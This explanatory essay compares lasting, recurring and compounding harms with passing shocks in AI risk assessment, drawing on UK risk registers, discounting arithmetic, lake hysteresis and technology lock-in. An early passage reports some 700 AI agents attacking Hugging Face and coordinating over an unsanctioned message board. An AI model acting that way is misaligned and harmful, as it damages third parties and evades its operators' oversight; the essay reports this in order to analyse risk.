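# Lasting change and passing shocks in AI risk assessment

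## What separates a passing shock from a lasting change?

Risk assessment means judging which harms could happen, how likely they are and how bad they would be. The possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) range from cyberattacks and engineered diseases to lost jobs and a decline in public trust, and assessors cannot attend to all of them at once. Which ones they focus on depends partly on how each harm would develop over time. Some harms fade and leave little behind, while others outlive their cause, return every year or keep growing.

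Two recent cases show why this is awkward. The Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) that about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent six days in July 2026 attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated over an unsanctioned message board.

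The other, less dramatic case comes from a study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had brought in AI to flag suspicious growths. When working without AI, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season might explain some of the drop.

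Whether the break-in or the Polish doctors' loss of skill should worry an analyst more depends on how long the effects last. The break-in looks worse because it involved hundreds of attacking agents and a named victim. But if Hugging Face soon repaired everything and the doctors never regain their skill, the loss of skill is more serious, because the clinics will miss growths for as long as those doctors work unaided. If instead a month of practice restores the skill, while the break-in showed other attackers a method they will remember, the break-in is more serious. Neither the number of agents nor the size of the drop in detection settles the question, and a study that stops three months after the change cannot show how long the loss lasts.

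### Five paths after a disturbance

A shock is an event with a start and an end that pushes a society or system away from its earlier path. To measure its effect, we should compare the system's actual path with the one it would have followed without the shock, which nobody can observe. If a port's trade grew every year until a storm and later returns to its pre-storm volume, the port has still lost the growth it would have had in the meantime.

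A fishing village is enough to picture what can happen next.

- **Full recovery.** A storm keeps the boats in harbour for a month. Then the crews go out again and land what they would have landed anyway. This is a transient harm, a loss that fades until the system is back on its path. Its half-life is the time in which half of the harm has faded: with a half-life of two years, a quarter remains after four years and an eighth after six.
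- **A permanent one-time loss.** The storm sinks one boat in ten and the owners cannot afford new ones. Every later catch is a tenth smaller than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect, because it lowers a quantity once and then stops. It is also a persistent harm, one that remains long after its cause has gone.
- **A recurring loss.** Sand blocks the harbour mouth each winter and costs the village a month of fishing. Every blockage passes, but the total keeps rising until somebody builds a breakwater. A recurring harm happens again and again because its cause stays in place, so removing the cause does end it.
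- **A widening loss.** The best skippers move away after the storm, apprentices learn from weaker teachers, and a catch that used to grow by 2% a year grows by 1%. This is a growth effect. Hardly anyone notices in the first year, and the gap is large in the thirtieth. A compounding harm is any loss of this type, in which each period's damage adds to or speeds up the next.
- **A jump to a new regime.** The village fishes so hard that too few adult fish remain to breed, and another species takes over the feeding grounds. The boats then stay at home for ten years and the old fish do not come back. A regime is a state that a system tends to stay in, or return to, after small disturbances, and the bay now has a different one.

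The empty bay is also a case of hysteresis, in which the present state depends on past shocks, so removing the cause (here, the fishing) does not undo the effect. In the related case of path dependence, early events decide which of several possible long-run outcomes a system reaches, as when the first village on a coast to build a cannery draws in the whole region's trade. Lock-in is a sharp narrowing of the possible long-run outcomes, after which change becomes very unlikely.

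The Hugging Face break-in is a discrete accident, meaning an AI failure or misuse whose date and extent an investigator can establish. The Polish finding would be one part of epistemic degradation if it holds up and other professions show the same effect. Epistemic degradation is a decline in a society's ability to learn, check claims and reason, through lost skills, trust or shared knowledge. The effects of either kind of harm can be temporary or permanent.

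### Speed and persistence

People tend to file sudden harms as temporary and slow ones as permanent. All four combinations of speed and persistence occur, though.

In a power cut, customers without a generator lose supply instantly, but most cuts are short and local, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A cyberattack on a data centre is just as sudden, but its effects can last far longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises an official British scenario in which technicians get systems running again within days or weeks, while restoring the lost information could take years. Some of the harm could be permanent, as the scenario also allows for up to 200 deaths.

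The decline in NATO members' defence budgets was a slow harm that people reversed. Many members let spending slide after the Cold War, and in 2014 only three met the alliance's target of 2% of GDP. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, an assessment of long-running dangers, puts the number expected to meet it in 2024 at 23. The decline had looked entrenched, but rising international tension turned it round within a decade.

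Many writers on AI most fear change that is both slow and lasting. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes how humans might gradually lose influence over their own institutions. Companies that do not automate risk becoming uncompetitive, states that hold back could lose power to those that do not, and each step hastens the next and is harder to reverse. This is an argument about incentives, and no society has yet gone through the whole process. Philosophers call the slow route to catastrophe the accumulative hypothesis, and the route through one overwhelming event the decisive hypothesis.

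Regulators have begun to treat speed and persistence separately. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI sign voluntarily, lists "high velocity" and "difficult or impossible to reverse" as two traits of a risk. The second trait includes both changes that need extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair and changes that nobody can repair. This grouping is convenient for a checklist but too coarse for ranking, since it puts a harm with a half-life of ten years under the same heading as a harm with no recovery. The code also has an entry for "compounding or cascading" risks, by which the Commission means chain reactions from one risk to another, not a single loss that grows with time.

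The code's glossary has a similar gap. The European Commission defines "risk modelling" there as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The term means nearly the same as "threat model", a detailed account of how AI could cause a particular harm. Such an account can meet the definition without covering anything after the day the harm occurs, so estimating how long the damage lasts takes additional work.

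Companies have drawn the line differently. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI tracks most closely the capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the severe harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". A sudden harm meets this criterion even if the world recovers from it, whereas a slow harm meets it only if no feasible remedy exists. Capabilities that would cause only slow, reversible harm are therefore left off the tracked list, although OpenAI may still study them. This seems defensible for a company deciding what to test before it releases a model, but it leaves nobody at the company clearly responsible for slow harms that people could reverse and don't.

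### How Britain divides acute from chronic risks

The UK government has the most developed official version of this distinction. Since 2008 it has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. It limited the 2023 edition to acute risks, which the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* defines as discrete events requiring an emergency response. It left out chronic risks to keep the register usable for emergency planners, and promised a separate process for them. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed in July 2025. The register's July 2026 edition covers 95 risks.

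The UK Government defines chronic risks as long-running problems that "erode" the country's economy, communities, way of life or security. It lists 26 of them under seven themes, with AI under technology and disinformation under society. Only 25 have a published chapter, because officials were still reviewing end-to-end encryption when the document came out. Other risks on the list include climate change, antimicrobial resistance, an ageing population and reliance on global supply chains.

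Chronic risks cause damage themselves and also make acute risks more likely and more serious. Climate change does this to severe weather, and drug-resistant microbes do it to disease outbreaks. For AI, the UK Government describes a scenario in which AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and more severe, firms try to hire more defenders, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many firms exposed. Three chronic risks (AI, changing cyber threats and missing skills) combine to produce a series of acute events. An analyst who counted only the attacks would see passing shocks and miss the chronic risks behind them. The government's 2026 guide explains that the officials who own each risk in the register must now provide evidence of how chronic risks show up in that risk and worsen it.

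Officials approach measurement very differently for the two kinds of risk. They score an acute risk on likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance of the event happening within five years, or within two for malicious acts, because attackers' threats change faster. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), judged by the worst consequences for human welfare, essential services, the economy and several other dimensions. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, has a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact of 5.

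The UK Government set this method aside for chronic risks, saying that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes it less effective. It gave little further explanation, but the difficulty is that a probability applies to an event that either happens within the window or does not. Climate change is already under way, so its likelihood is 100%, which is no use to a planner, and its measured impact depends on when the window ends. A five-year window would include the arrival of a flood but only a small part of a thirty-year decline.

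Officials used literature reviews, workshops on possible futures and maps of how the risks contribute to one another, rather than scores. This is probably the right choice for understanding each risk, but the results cannot be compared on a common scale with the register or with each other. A minister with one budget cannot tell from the two documents whether AI's slow effects deserve more money than river flooding.

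### What the government expects from AI and disinformation

The government says the analysis is not about predicting the future, and nearly every forward-looking statement in it contains a "could" or a "may". The AI chapter still includes some cautious expectations. In the short term, AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust of government, media and technology companies, especially among people who lose work, and easier access to AI could help less sophisticated attackers. For the longer term, the government treats the scale of job losses as uncertain. It sees possible unemployment and a lack of training opportunities, but AI might also open some jobs to more people by lowering the skill required. An AI arms race might make it harder to reach international agreement on misuse.

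Some of this is already happening. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) described realistic AI deepfakes as spreading fake news "faster than ever" and threatening trust in public institutions. How much difference they have made is harder to establish. The House of Lords Library agrees that AI has made false information easier, quicker and cheaper to spread, but notes that no reliable statistics exist on the reach of deliberate disinformation.

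Trust in news among UK citizens fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, according to the disinformation chapter. Almost all of that fall came before chatbots were widely used, so it is poor evidence about AI, but it shows that trust can fall a long way in eight years. The government expects AI to make convincing falsehoods easier to produce. It suggests that, in the longer run, lost trust could lead people to disengage from democracy, and mistrust of experts could reduce vaccine uptake. Misinformation could also make a flood worse by changing how residents deal with the authorities and hampering the emergency response.

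The same chapter describes how the damage might be reversed. People may turn to sources they already trust as other information becomes less reliable, and better media literacy could raise trust in fact-based news. So the government has placed disinformation on its chronic list without treating the damage as permanent. "Chronic" means that a danger goes on for years and wears things down, but the definition doesn't cover whether the damage would heal if the danger stopped.

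An acute risk can have lasting effects. The Cabinet Office wrote in 2023 that Covid-19, the gravest acute risk of recent years, "will have consequences into the future". Gradual processes can also appear among acute risks. The 2026 register has a new section on interference in democracy, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes "deterioration of the online information space", a gradual process, as one possible form of interference.

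The jump to a new regime fits the division between acute and chronic risks least well. In September 2025 a parliamentary question asked what the government had done to consider climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself, when it updated the register that January. The minister, Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied without mentioning tipping points. He said that the register deals with discrete events likely within two to five years, and that chronic trends can alter their likelihood and impact. A tipping point builds up slowly, like a chronic risk, but the change may then come quickly, like an acute one, and a planner cannot tell from either heading whether the old state will return.

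## How much worse is a harm that lasts, recurs or compounds?

British officials score floods and pandemics on a common scale but leave out slow problems such as disinformation. A simple way to compare the two kinds of harm is to add up all the damage each does over time. This requires estimating the initial loss, how quickly it fades, how often it returns, and how much a future loss counts compared with one today.

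Economists discount future losses. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a £100 loss counts as about £98 if it comes next year and about £50 if it comes in 35 years. People disagree about the right rate, so 2% is only a convenient starting point.

### Adding up the years

Suppose a loss starts at D a year and fades at rate d, so that after t years it is D·e^(−dt) a year. Discounting at rate r multiplies this by e^(−rt), which gives a present value of D·e^(−(r+d)t). The total discounted loss over all future time is D/(r + d).

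The fading rate d is 0.693 divided by the half-life in years. At a 2% discount rate, a loss with a half-life of one year totals about 1.4D, one with a half-life of ten years totals about 11D, and one that never fades totals 50D. A shock with a one-year half-life would have to start about 36 times as large as a permanent loss to do as much damage.

Suppose a recurring harm happens q times a year on average, and each event does total damage L. The expected damage is qL a year while the cause remains. If the cause is permanent, the present value of that damage is qL/r, where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 2%, a cause that produces one event every 50 years does as much damage as a single event today. If events come every ten years, the total is five times the damage of one event, so removing the cause is worth far more than cleaning up once.

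Suppose a harm permanently lowers the growth rate of output by g. If output would otherwise stay at Y a year, its total value discounted at rate r would be Y/r. With the harm, output shrinks at rate g and the total is Y/(r + g), so the harm reduces discounted output by Yg/(r(r + g)).

At a 2% discount rate, a permanent drag of 0.1 percentage points on annual growth would cost about 2.4 years' output. A slump that wiped out 30% of output for one year, followed by a full recovery, would cost 0.3 years' output, an eighth as much, even though it would dominate the news and few people would notice the drag. The drag's total cost would take about thirty years to exceed the slump's. If the drag stopped after ten years, it would leave output 1% lower for good and cost about 0.45 years' output. So most of the 2.4-year estimate depends on assuming that the drag continues for many decades.

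The formula also assumes that output would stay flat without the drag. If output would otherwise grow by 1% a year, later losses fall on a larger economy, and the discount rate in the formula should be 2% minus 1%, or 1%. The cost then rises to about nine years of today's output.

The simplest way to model a jump to a new regime is as a chance p of losing D a year forever. The expected present value of that loss is pD/r. At a discount rate of 2%, a 3% chance of such a loss comes to 1.5D, slightly more than a certain loss that starts at D a year and has a half-life of one year.

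### Harms that were coming anyway

All of these sums compare the harm with a world in which it never happens. Often it would have happened later from some other cause. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to allow for this. They consider an event that brings about some state of affairs, good or bad, and split the resulting change in value into three factors:

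- **Significance** is the average value, or harm, per year during the extra time for which the event makes the state last.
- **Persistence** is how long the state lasts in total, given the event.
- **Contingency** is the share of that time which is due to the event. It is 1 if the state would never have come about otherwise and 0 if the event made no difference to how long it lasted.

If the state lasts T years, the event added ΔT of those years, and the change in value is ΔV, then the factors are the change in value per added year (ΔV/ΔT), the number of years the state lasts (T), and the fraction of those years that the event added (ΔT/T). Their product is ΔV.

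Suppose AI-written summaries draw so many readers away from a town's newspaper that it closes this year, and the town then has no paper for 60 years. The paper was already losing money and would have closed three years later anyway. Going without one costs the town £100,000 a year through worse decisions and unnoticed waste, or £6 million over the 60 years before any discounting. The summaries account for only three of those years, a contingency of 0.05, so they do £300,000 of harm. A flood that costs the same town £100,000 a year for five years, and would not otherwise have happened, has a contingency of 1. It does £500,000 of harm, more than the summaries do, even though the town goes without a paper for twelve times as long as the flood damage lasts.

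Contingency is probably the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, an analyst who attributed any further decline in British trust in news entirely to AI would be assuming a contingency of 1 without evidence. Claims about AI lock-in need the same check, because AI isn't responsible for an outcome that would have happened without it.

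The framework fits badly when an event makes an existing problem worse without making it last longer, because ΔT is then zero and significance is undefined. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative in which significance is the average value per year given the event, and contingency is the proportion of the total value that the event accounts for. This version suits AI-made disinformation better, because false news already existed and the worry is partly that there will be more of it.

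They also warn against multiplying averages. Suppose a harm is equally likely to cost £100 million a year for one year or £1 million a year for 100 years. The total is £100 million either way, before discounting. But the average yearly cost is £50.5 million and the average duration is 50.5 years, and multiplying them gives more than £2.5 billion, over 25 times the true total. Assessors who ask one group of experts how bad a harm would be and another how long it would last could easily make this mistake.

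### Risks of staying and risks of changing

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risks and step risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, such as living on a planet with no defence against asteroids, and it grows the longer people stay in that situation. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new situation, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

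A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over 50 years and 10% over a century, which is a reason to reduce it early. For a transition risk, there is no general presumption for or against delay, because waiting helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer. If the loss is L and the discount rate is r, a state risk with annual probability q has an expected loss of qL/r, and a transition risk with probability p has an expected loss of pL. At a 2% discount rate, a 0.1% annual risk is therefore about as bad as a single 5% risk of the same loss.

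An EA Forum post describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That label fits the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) better than it fits break-ins by AI agents, which can recur for as long as companies run them.

Bostrom has applied the distinction between state and step risks to AI in different ways. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on his book *Superintelligence*, he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now, and for them waiting is dangerous because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares the choice to a heart patient's choice between the risk of dying in surgery and a small daily risk that accumulates.

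In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The result depends heavily on how long the benefit lasts. It also depends on leaving out people not yet born, who might never exist if superintelligence is launched but who gain nothing from launching it sooner.

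### When the danger does not go away

Preventing a disaster this century is worth less if another one is likely next century. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much less for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

In his basic model, every century of human life has the same value, the risk of extinction is the same in each century, and people today can reduce it only in their own. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries on average, because humanity can expect to last that long at a 20% risk, counting the century just saved. The benefit is 0.1 × 5, or half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but humanity can expect to last 50 centuries, so the benefit is again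 half a century. Even removing the whole risk for one century is worth no more than one century of human life.

This is awkward for people who believe both that the danger is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Their best reply is that the danger is temporary, an idea known as the time of perils. If humanity will be nearly safe after a short dangerous period, surviving that period opens up a very long future. Thorstad agrees that this can change the answer. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 of a century. In his comparison, a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should spend a great deal on surviving it, but a person who faces that chance every day for a year will almost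 certainly die whatever happens.

The dispute is therefore about whether the risk will soon fall very low. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them weak:

- Humanity may grow wiser, but those who hope for this have not explained how wisdom would cut the risk many times over.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. The economic model behind this idea treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology.
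- Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not for a long time against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. This is a large omission, because many people who expect the period to be short think AI will end it.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that the risk will never fall to almost nothing. The arithmetic supports this objection. If the two-century case has a probability of 10% and the danger otherwise never ends, the expected benefit of the same cut is about 1.7 centuries, and nearly all of it comes from the two-century case, even though that case is unlikely. Thorstad's argument still shows that a high estimate of today's danger does not by itself make prevention more valuable.

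The same reasoning applies to harms far short of extinction. If a city repairs its computer systems but leaves the weakness that let attackers in, the repair lasts only until the next attack.

### Do most effects wash out?

A sceptic might argue that analysts should look only at the first few years after an event, because so much else happens in the following decades that the event's effects disappear.

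Random noise does not by itself shrink the expected effect of a change, though it makes the effect harder to see. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives the example of a society whose moral values drift up or down at random. If somebody moves them up one step, they will be one step higher on average at every later date than they would otherwise have been, however far they drift in the meantime.

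For an effect to wash out, a later event has to leave the world in the same condition as if the earlier change had never happened. Tarsney calls this a nullifying event. One example is a recession that would have closed the town's newspaper anyway, and another is a new technology that makes a lost skill useless. If such events arrive at a steady rate of n a year, they have the same effect as adding n to the discount rate, and the discounted total harm from a fading loss becomes D/(r + d + n).

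At a 2% discount rate, a nullifying event every 20 years on average reduces the total harm of an otherwise permanent loss from 50D to 14D. The total for a loss with a one-year half-life falls only from 1.4D to 1.3D, so the longer-lasting loss is still about eleven times worse. Washing out therefore weakens the case for attending to lasting harms but doesn't overturn it, unless nullifying events are very frequent.

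Tarsney tests the objection on a much longer scale. He compares spending $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction with spending it on health programmes in poor countries, which he assumes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. He also assumes that if all of humanity worked for a thousand years on surviving that long, it could raise its chance of doing so by one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. He counts only benefits that come after those thousand years.

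If people never leave the solar system, preventing extinction does more good only when nullifying events happen less than about once in 80 million years. If they settle other stars, once in 7,400 years is rare enough, because the value at stake keeps growing as they spread. Both thresholds rest on deliberately harsh assumptions. If the effect on survival is one in ten billion and the solar system holds a hundred times as much value, the first threshold becomes about once in 170 years.

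To allow for uncertainty, Tarsney then assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events happen less than once in a million years. These probabilities are enough to make preventing extinction 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. He concludes that the long-run case holds despite the objection if people maximise expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, which many people are unwilling to act on.

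Assessing AI harms that might last for decades does not require such extreme numbers. One of Tarsney's side remarks may matter more for these harms. He suspects that reforms of institutions and social values are easier to undo than human survival, or easier to achieve later if they fail now, so nullifying events would come sooner for them. Damage to trust or professional skill seems more like institutional change than like extinction, so the washing-out objection is stronger for such damage.

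Analysts may also be unable to foresee which effects will last. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, though it stayed above chance. This is a reason to put wide ranges on estimates of persistence, but not to assume that persistence is zero.

### How far the answer depends on the inputs

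The table gives the total cost of several harms at three discount rates. D is the loss in the first year and Y is a year's output.

| Harm | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with a one-year half-life | 1.4D | 1.4D | 1.3D |
| Loss with a ten-year half-life | 12.6D | 11.2D | 8.4D |
| Loss with a hundred-year half-life | 59D | 37D | 18D |
| Permanent loss | 100D | 50D | 20D |
| Permanent growth drag of 0.1 percentage points | 9.1Y | 2.4Y | 0.4Y |

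The discount rate hardly affects harms that pass quickly, but lowering it from 5% to 1% multiplies the cost of a permanent loss by five and the cost of the growth drag by 23. The rate can also change which harm is worse. Above about 6%, the one-year slump of 30% costs more than the growth drag. At a rate of zero, every permanent loss, however small, has an infinite cost, so the formula can't be used to rank them.

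Analysts therefore need to say why they discount. Thorstad notes that rates of several percent a year are standard for climate damage and public policy. One reason to discount is that nobody may be around to bear the loss. A 20% risk of extinction per century supports a rate of only about 0.2% a year, and at that rate a permanent loss adds up to roughly 450D. Another reason is pure time preference, the view that harms matter less simply because they come later. Many philosophers find this view hard to defend.

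Bostrom's surgery example is just as sensitive to the discount rate. A 3% rate lowers the acceptable chance of catastrophe from 97% to about 44%. The rate is easy to include because years of life under a constant risk of death add up in the same way as a fading loss. In Bostrom's fuller model, in which safety can improve over time, the same rate changes the best choice in some borderline cases from launching immediately to waiting a little.

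Even so, persistence usually makes the larger difference. At a 2% discount rate, the total loss is 36 times as large with no recovery as with a one-year half-life, and at 5% it is still 15 times as large. An analyst may know the first-year loss to within a factor of two but have little idea which row of the table applies.

Averaging the possibilities does not make this problem smaller. Suppose a harm has a 90% chance of fading with a half-life of one year and a 10% chance of being permanent. At a 2% discount rate, its expected total harm is 6.3D, and four-fifths of that comes from the chance that it is permanent. If those were the odds for the Polish endoscopists, a later study that found the doctors recovering with a one-year half-life would cut the estimate to 1.4D, and one that convincingly ruled out recovery would raise it to 50D. A more exact count of the growths they missed in the first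 three months could not change the estimate nearly as much.

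## How can a temporary shock have permanent effects?

To estimate the chance that a harm is permanent, an analyst needs to know what would stop the system from recovering after the shock ends. Ecologists have worked out one answer in detail for lakes. Economists and historians have proposed others for technologies, skills and governments.

### A lake with two stable states

Shallow lakes that receive a lot of fertiliser and sewage sometimes flip from clear to green. Phosphorus feeds algae, which block the light and kill the plants on the lake bed. The water fleas that live among the plants and eat algae die too. The mud then releases phosphorus that settled there earlier, which feeds more algae.

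Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change*, described this process with one equation. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, give it in simplified units:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and a is the load, the phosphorus that flows in from farms and sewers. The lake loses phosphorus at rate b, because some settles and some flows out. The last term is the phosphorus that comes back from the mud. It is close to zero in a clear lake, rises steeply when x is around 0.6 and levels off at 1.

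The lake is in balance when inflow and release together equal losses. What happens as the load changes depends on b:

| Loss rate b | Clear lake is lost when the load rises past | Clear lake returns when the load falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.054 | never, even at zero load |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | no jump | no jump |

With b at 0.52, a lake turns green when the load reaches about 0.074, and it stays green until the load falls to little more than a quarter of that. This gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. Because of it, a council that cut pollution back to just under 0.074 would see almost no improvement.

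The boundaries between the rows come from the release term. The mud releases at most 0.5 per unit of phosphorus in the water. If b is below 0.5, release alone can match the losses, and the lake stays green even with no inflow. If b is above about 0.65, losses always rise faster than release as phosphorus builds up, so the process never runs away and the lake responds smoothly whether inflow rises or falls. Carpenter and colleagues call the three types of lake, from lowest b to highest, irreversible, hysteretic and reversible.

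A brief shock can also tip the lake while the load stays the same. With b = 0.52 and a steady load of 0.05, the lake can rest at x = 0.13 (clear) or at x = 1.31 (green), with a dividing line at 0.58. A spill that adds 0.4 takes the clear lake to 0.53, and it slowly clears again. A spill only a quarter larger, adding 0.5, takes it to 0.63, and it then rises to 1.31 and stays there permanently if the load doesn't change. Cutting the load to zero would eventually clear the lake, but if the council restored the old load while x was still above 0.58, the lake would turn green again.

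Small shocks can do the same if they come often enough. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018) uses a lake model of this type to work out which combinations of shock size and frequency a clear lake can survive. In the example above, one spill of 0.2 is harmless. The lake can also survive a spill of 0.2 every ten units of the model's time, but one every eight units leaves it too little time to recover. It ends up green, and stays green even if the spills stop.

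Mäler and colleagues also asked how much pollution a community should allow if it values both farming and clear water. With b at 0.6 and a fairly high value on clear water, the best constant load is 0.100, only about 2% below the point at which the lake flips. That margin is too small for a real lake, where nobody knows the threshold so exactly. Carpenter and colleagues found that allowing for weather, policy delays and uncertainty about the lake's properties usually lowers the best load.

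The mechanism works only if the reinforcing loop is strong enough to outpace the losses and a load or spill is large enough to set it off. It also fails if somebody can act on the lake directly instead of on the load. Mäler and colleagues mention releasing certain fish, which changes the food web and therefore b. A manager could also remove phosphorus from the water until x is below 0.58.

Lakes sometimes stay green after a clean-up. Jacqui Meyers, an Australian researcher, describes a lake where a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus flowing in by 80% in 1973. The water near the bottom still lacked oxygen in 1981, because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus.

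But a lake that has not recovered after eight years may just be recovering slowly, so the delay does not prove that it has two stable states. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports that farm soils have stored so much phosphorus that they may keep leaking it into lakes for centuries. In that case, the cause persists even if farmers stop adding fertiliser. The distinction affects the remedy, because a lake in a second stable state might need only one large intervention, while a lake fed by leaking soil needs better soil management for generations.

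### When an early lead decides the outcome

Phosphorus in the lake becomes self-sustaining because the more there is, the more is released. A technology can also sustain itself because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Economists call this increasing returns.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives a simple model of how a temporary shock can have permanent effects. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each person chooses one technology and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology is worth more to a newcomer the more people have already adopted it.

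Suppose people who prefer A get 5 points from A or 2 from B, while people who prefer B get 1 from A or 2 from B. Everyone also gets one extra point for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. A is the better technology for this population, since people who prefer A gain 3 points from having it instead of B, and the others lose only 1.

Suppose that, by chance, five of the first six arrivals prefer B and each of the six picks their favourite. B then has five users and A has one. The seventh arrival prefers A, but chooses B because A would give them 5 + 1 = 6 and B would give them 2 + 5 = 7. Everybody afterwards also chooses B, whatever they prefer. In this example, B wins for good once it is four users ahead, and A wins once it is two ahead. If people break ties in favour of the technology they prefer, the worse technology takes the whole market a third of the time.

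Lock-in also becomes more expensive to undo with every new user, even after the accident of who came first is over. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would have persuaded the seventh person to choose A. After 100 adopters, 99 of whom chose B, the next person who prefers A would need a subsidy of more than 95.

With diminishing returns, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, so the two technologies share the market and early accidents average out. Arthur's result also depends on people being unable to wait and on nobody owning either technology, since an owner of A could have given away the first few copies. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also found that lock-in can be worse when people have rational expectations about what later adopters will choose.

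The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that the printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to stop the metal arms from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the early 1880s. But the inventors of touch typing then taught it on QWERTY. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on it.

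David attributed the lock-in to three conditions: the machine and the typist's skill have to match, the whole system gets cheaper as more people use it, and the investment in learning is hard to reverse. He thought the industry had standardised on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

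*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) also calls its inferiority a misconception. Liebowitz and Margolis argue more broadly that costly lock-in is rare. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates the undisputed claim that the past influences the future from the claim that it traps people in choices that no longer make sense. If a rival were much better, somebody could usually make money by organising the switch.

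This objection seems strong for keyboards, but it concerns the size of the loss, not how long the outcome lasts. QWERTY has lasted well over a century, but if it is as good as Dvorak, the loss is close to zero however long it lasts. The profit argument is also weaker outside markets. Nobody can easily sell a country a better electoral system or a restored habit of checking sources, so harmful lock-in may be more common there than among keyboards, though neither side of the keyboard debate has tested this.

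### Skills that people keep only by using them

Some things fade unless people keep renewing them, such as a surgeon's skill or factory workers' knowledge of how to build a particular engine.

Decay alone does not make a loss permanent, though recovery may be slow. Suppose a skill halves every four years without practice, and practice normally adds just enough to keep it steady. If practice stops for eight years, the skill falls to a quarter of its old level. When the old amount of practice resumes, the gap below the old level halves every four years, from 75% to about 38% after four years and 19% after eight.

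The loss becomes permanent when people need the skill to rebuild it. For example, a craft might have members who work for 30 years and are spread evenly across all ages. If nobody enters for ten years, a third of the members retire, and the rest can train replacements. After 30 years without new entrants, nobody is left to teach. The dividing line here is the length of a career, as x = 0.58 is for the lake.

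The loss of a skill can also last because people no longer have a reason to practise it. If a machine does the work well enough, few people will spend years learning to do it by hand, so skill levels stay low even though teachers are available. Whether this is harmful depends on whether anybody will need the skill again, for example when the machine fails. Economists have similarly suggested that unemployment can stay high after a slump because people who are out of work for years lose skills and contacts.

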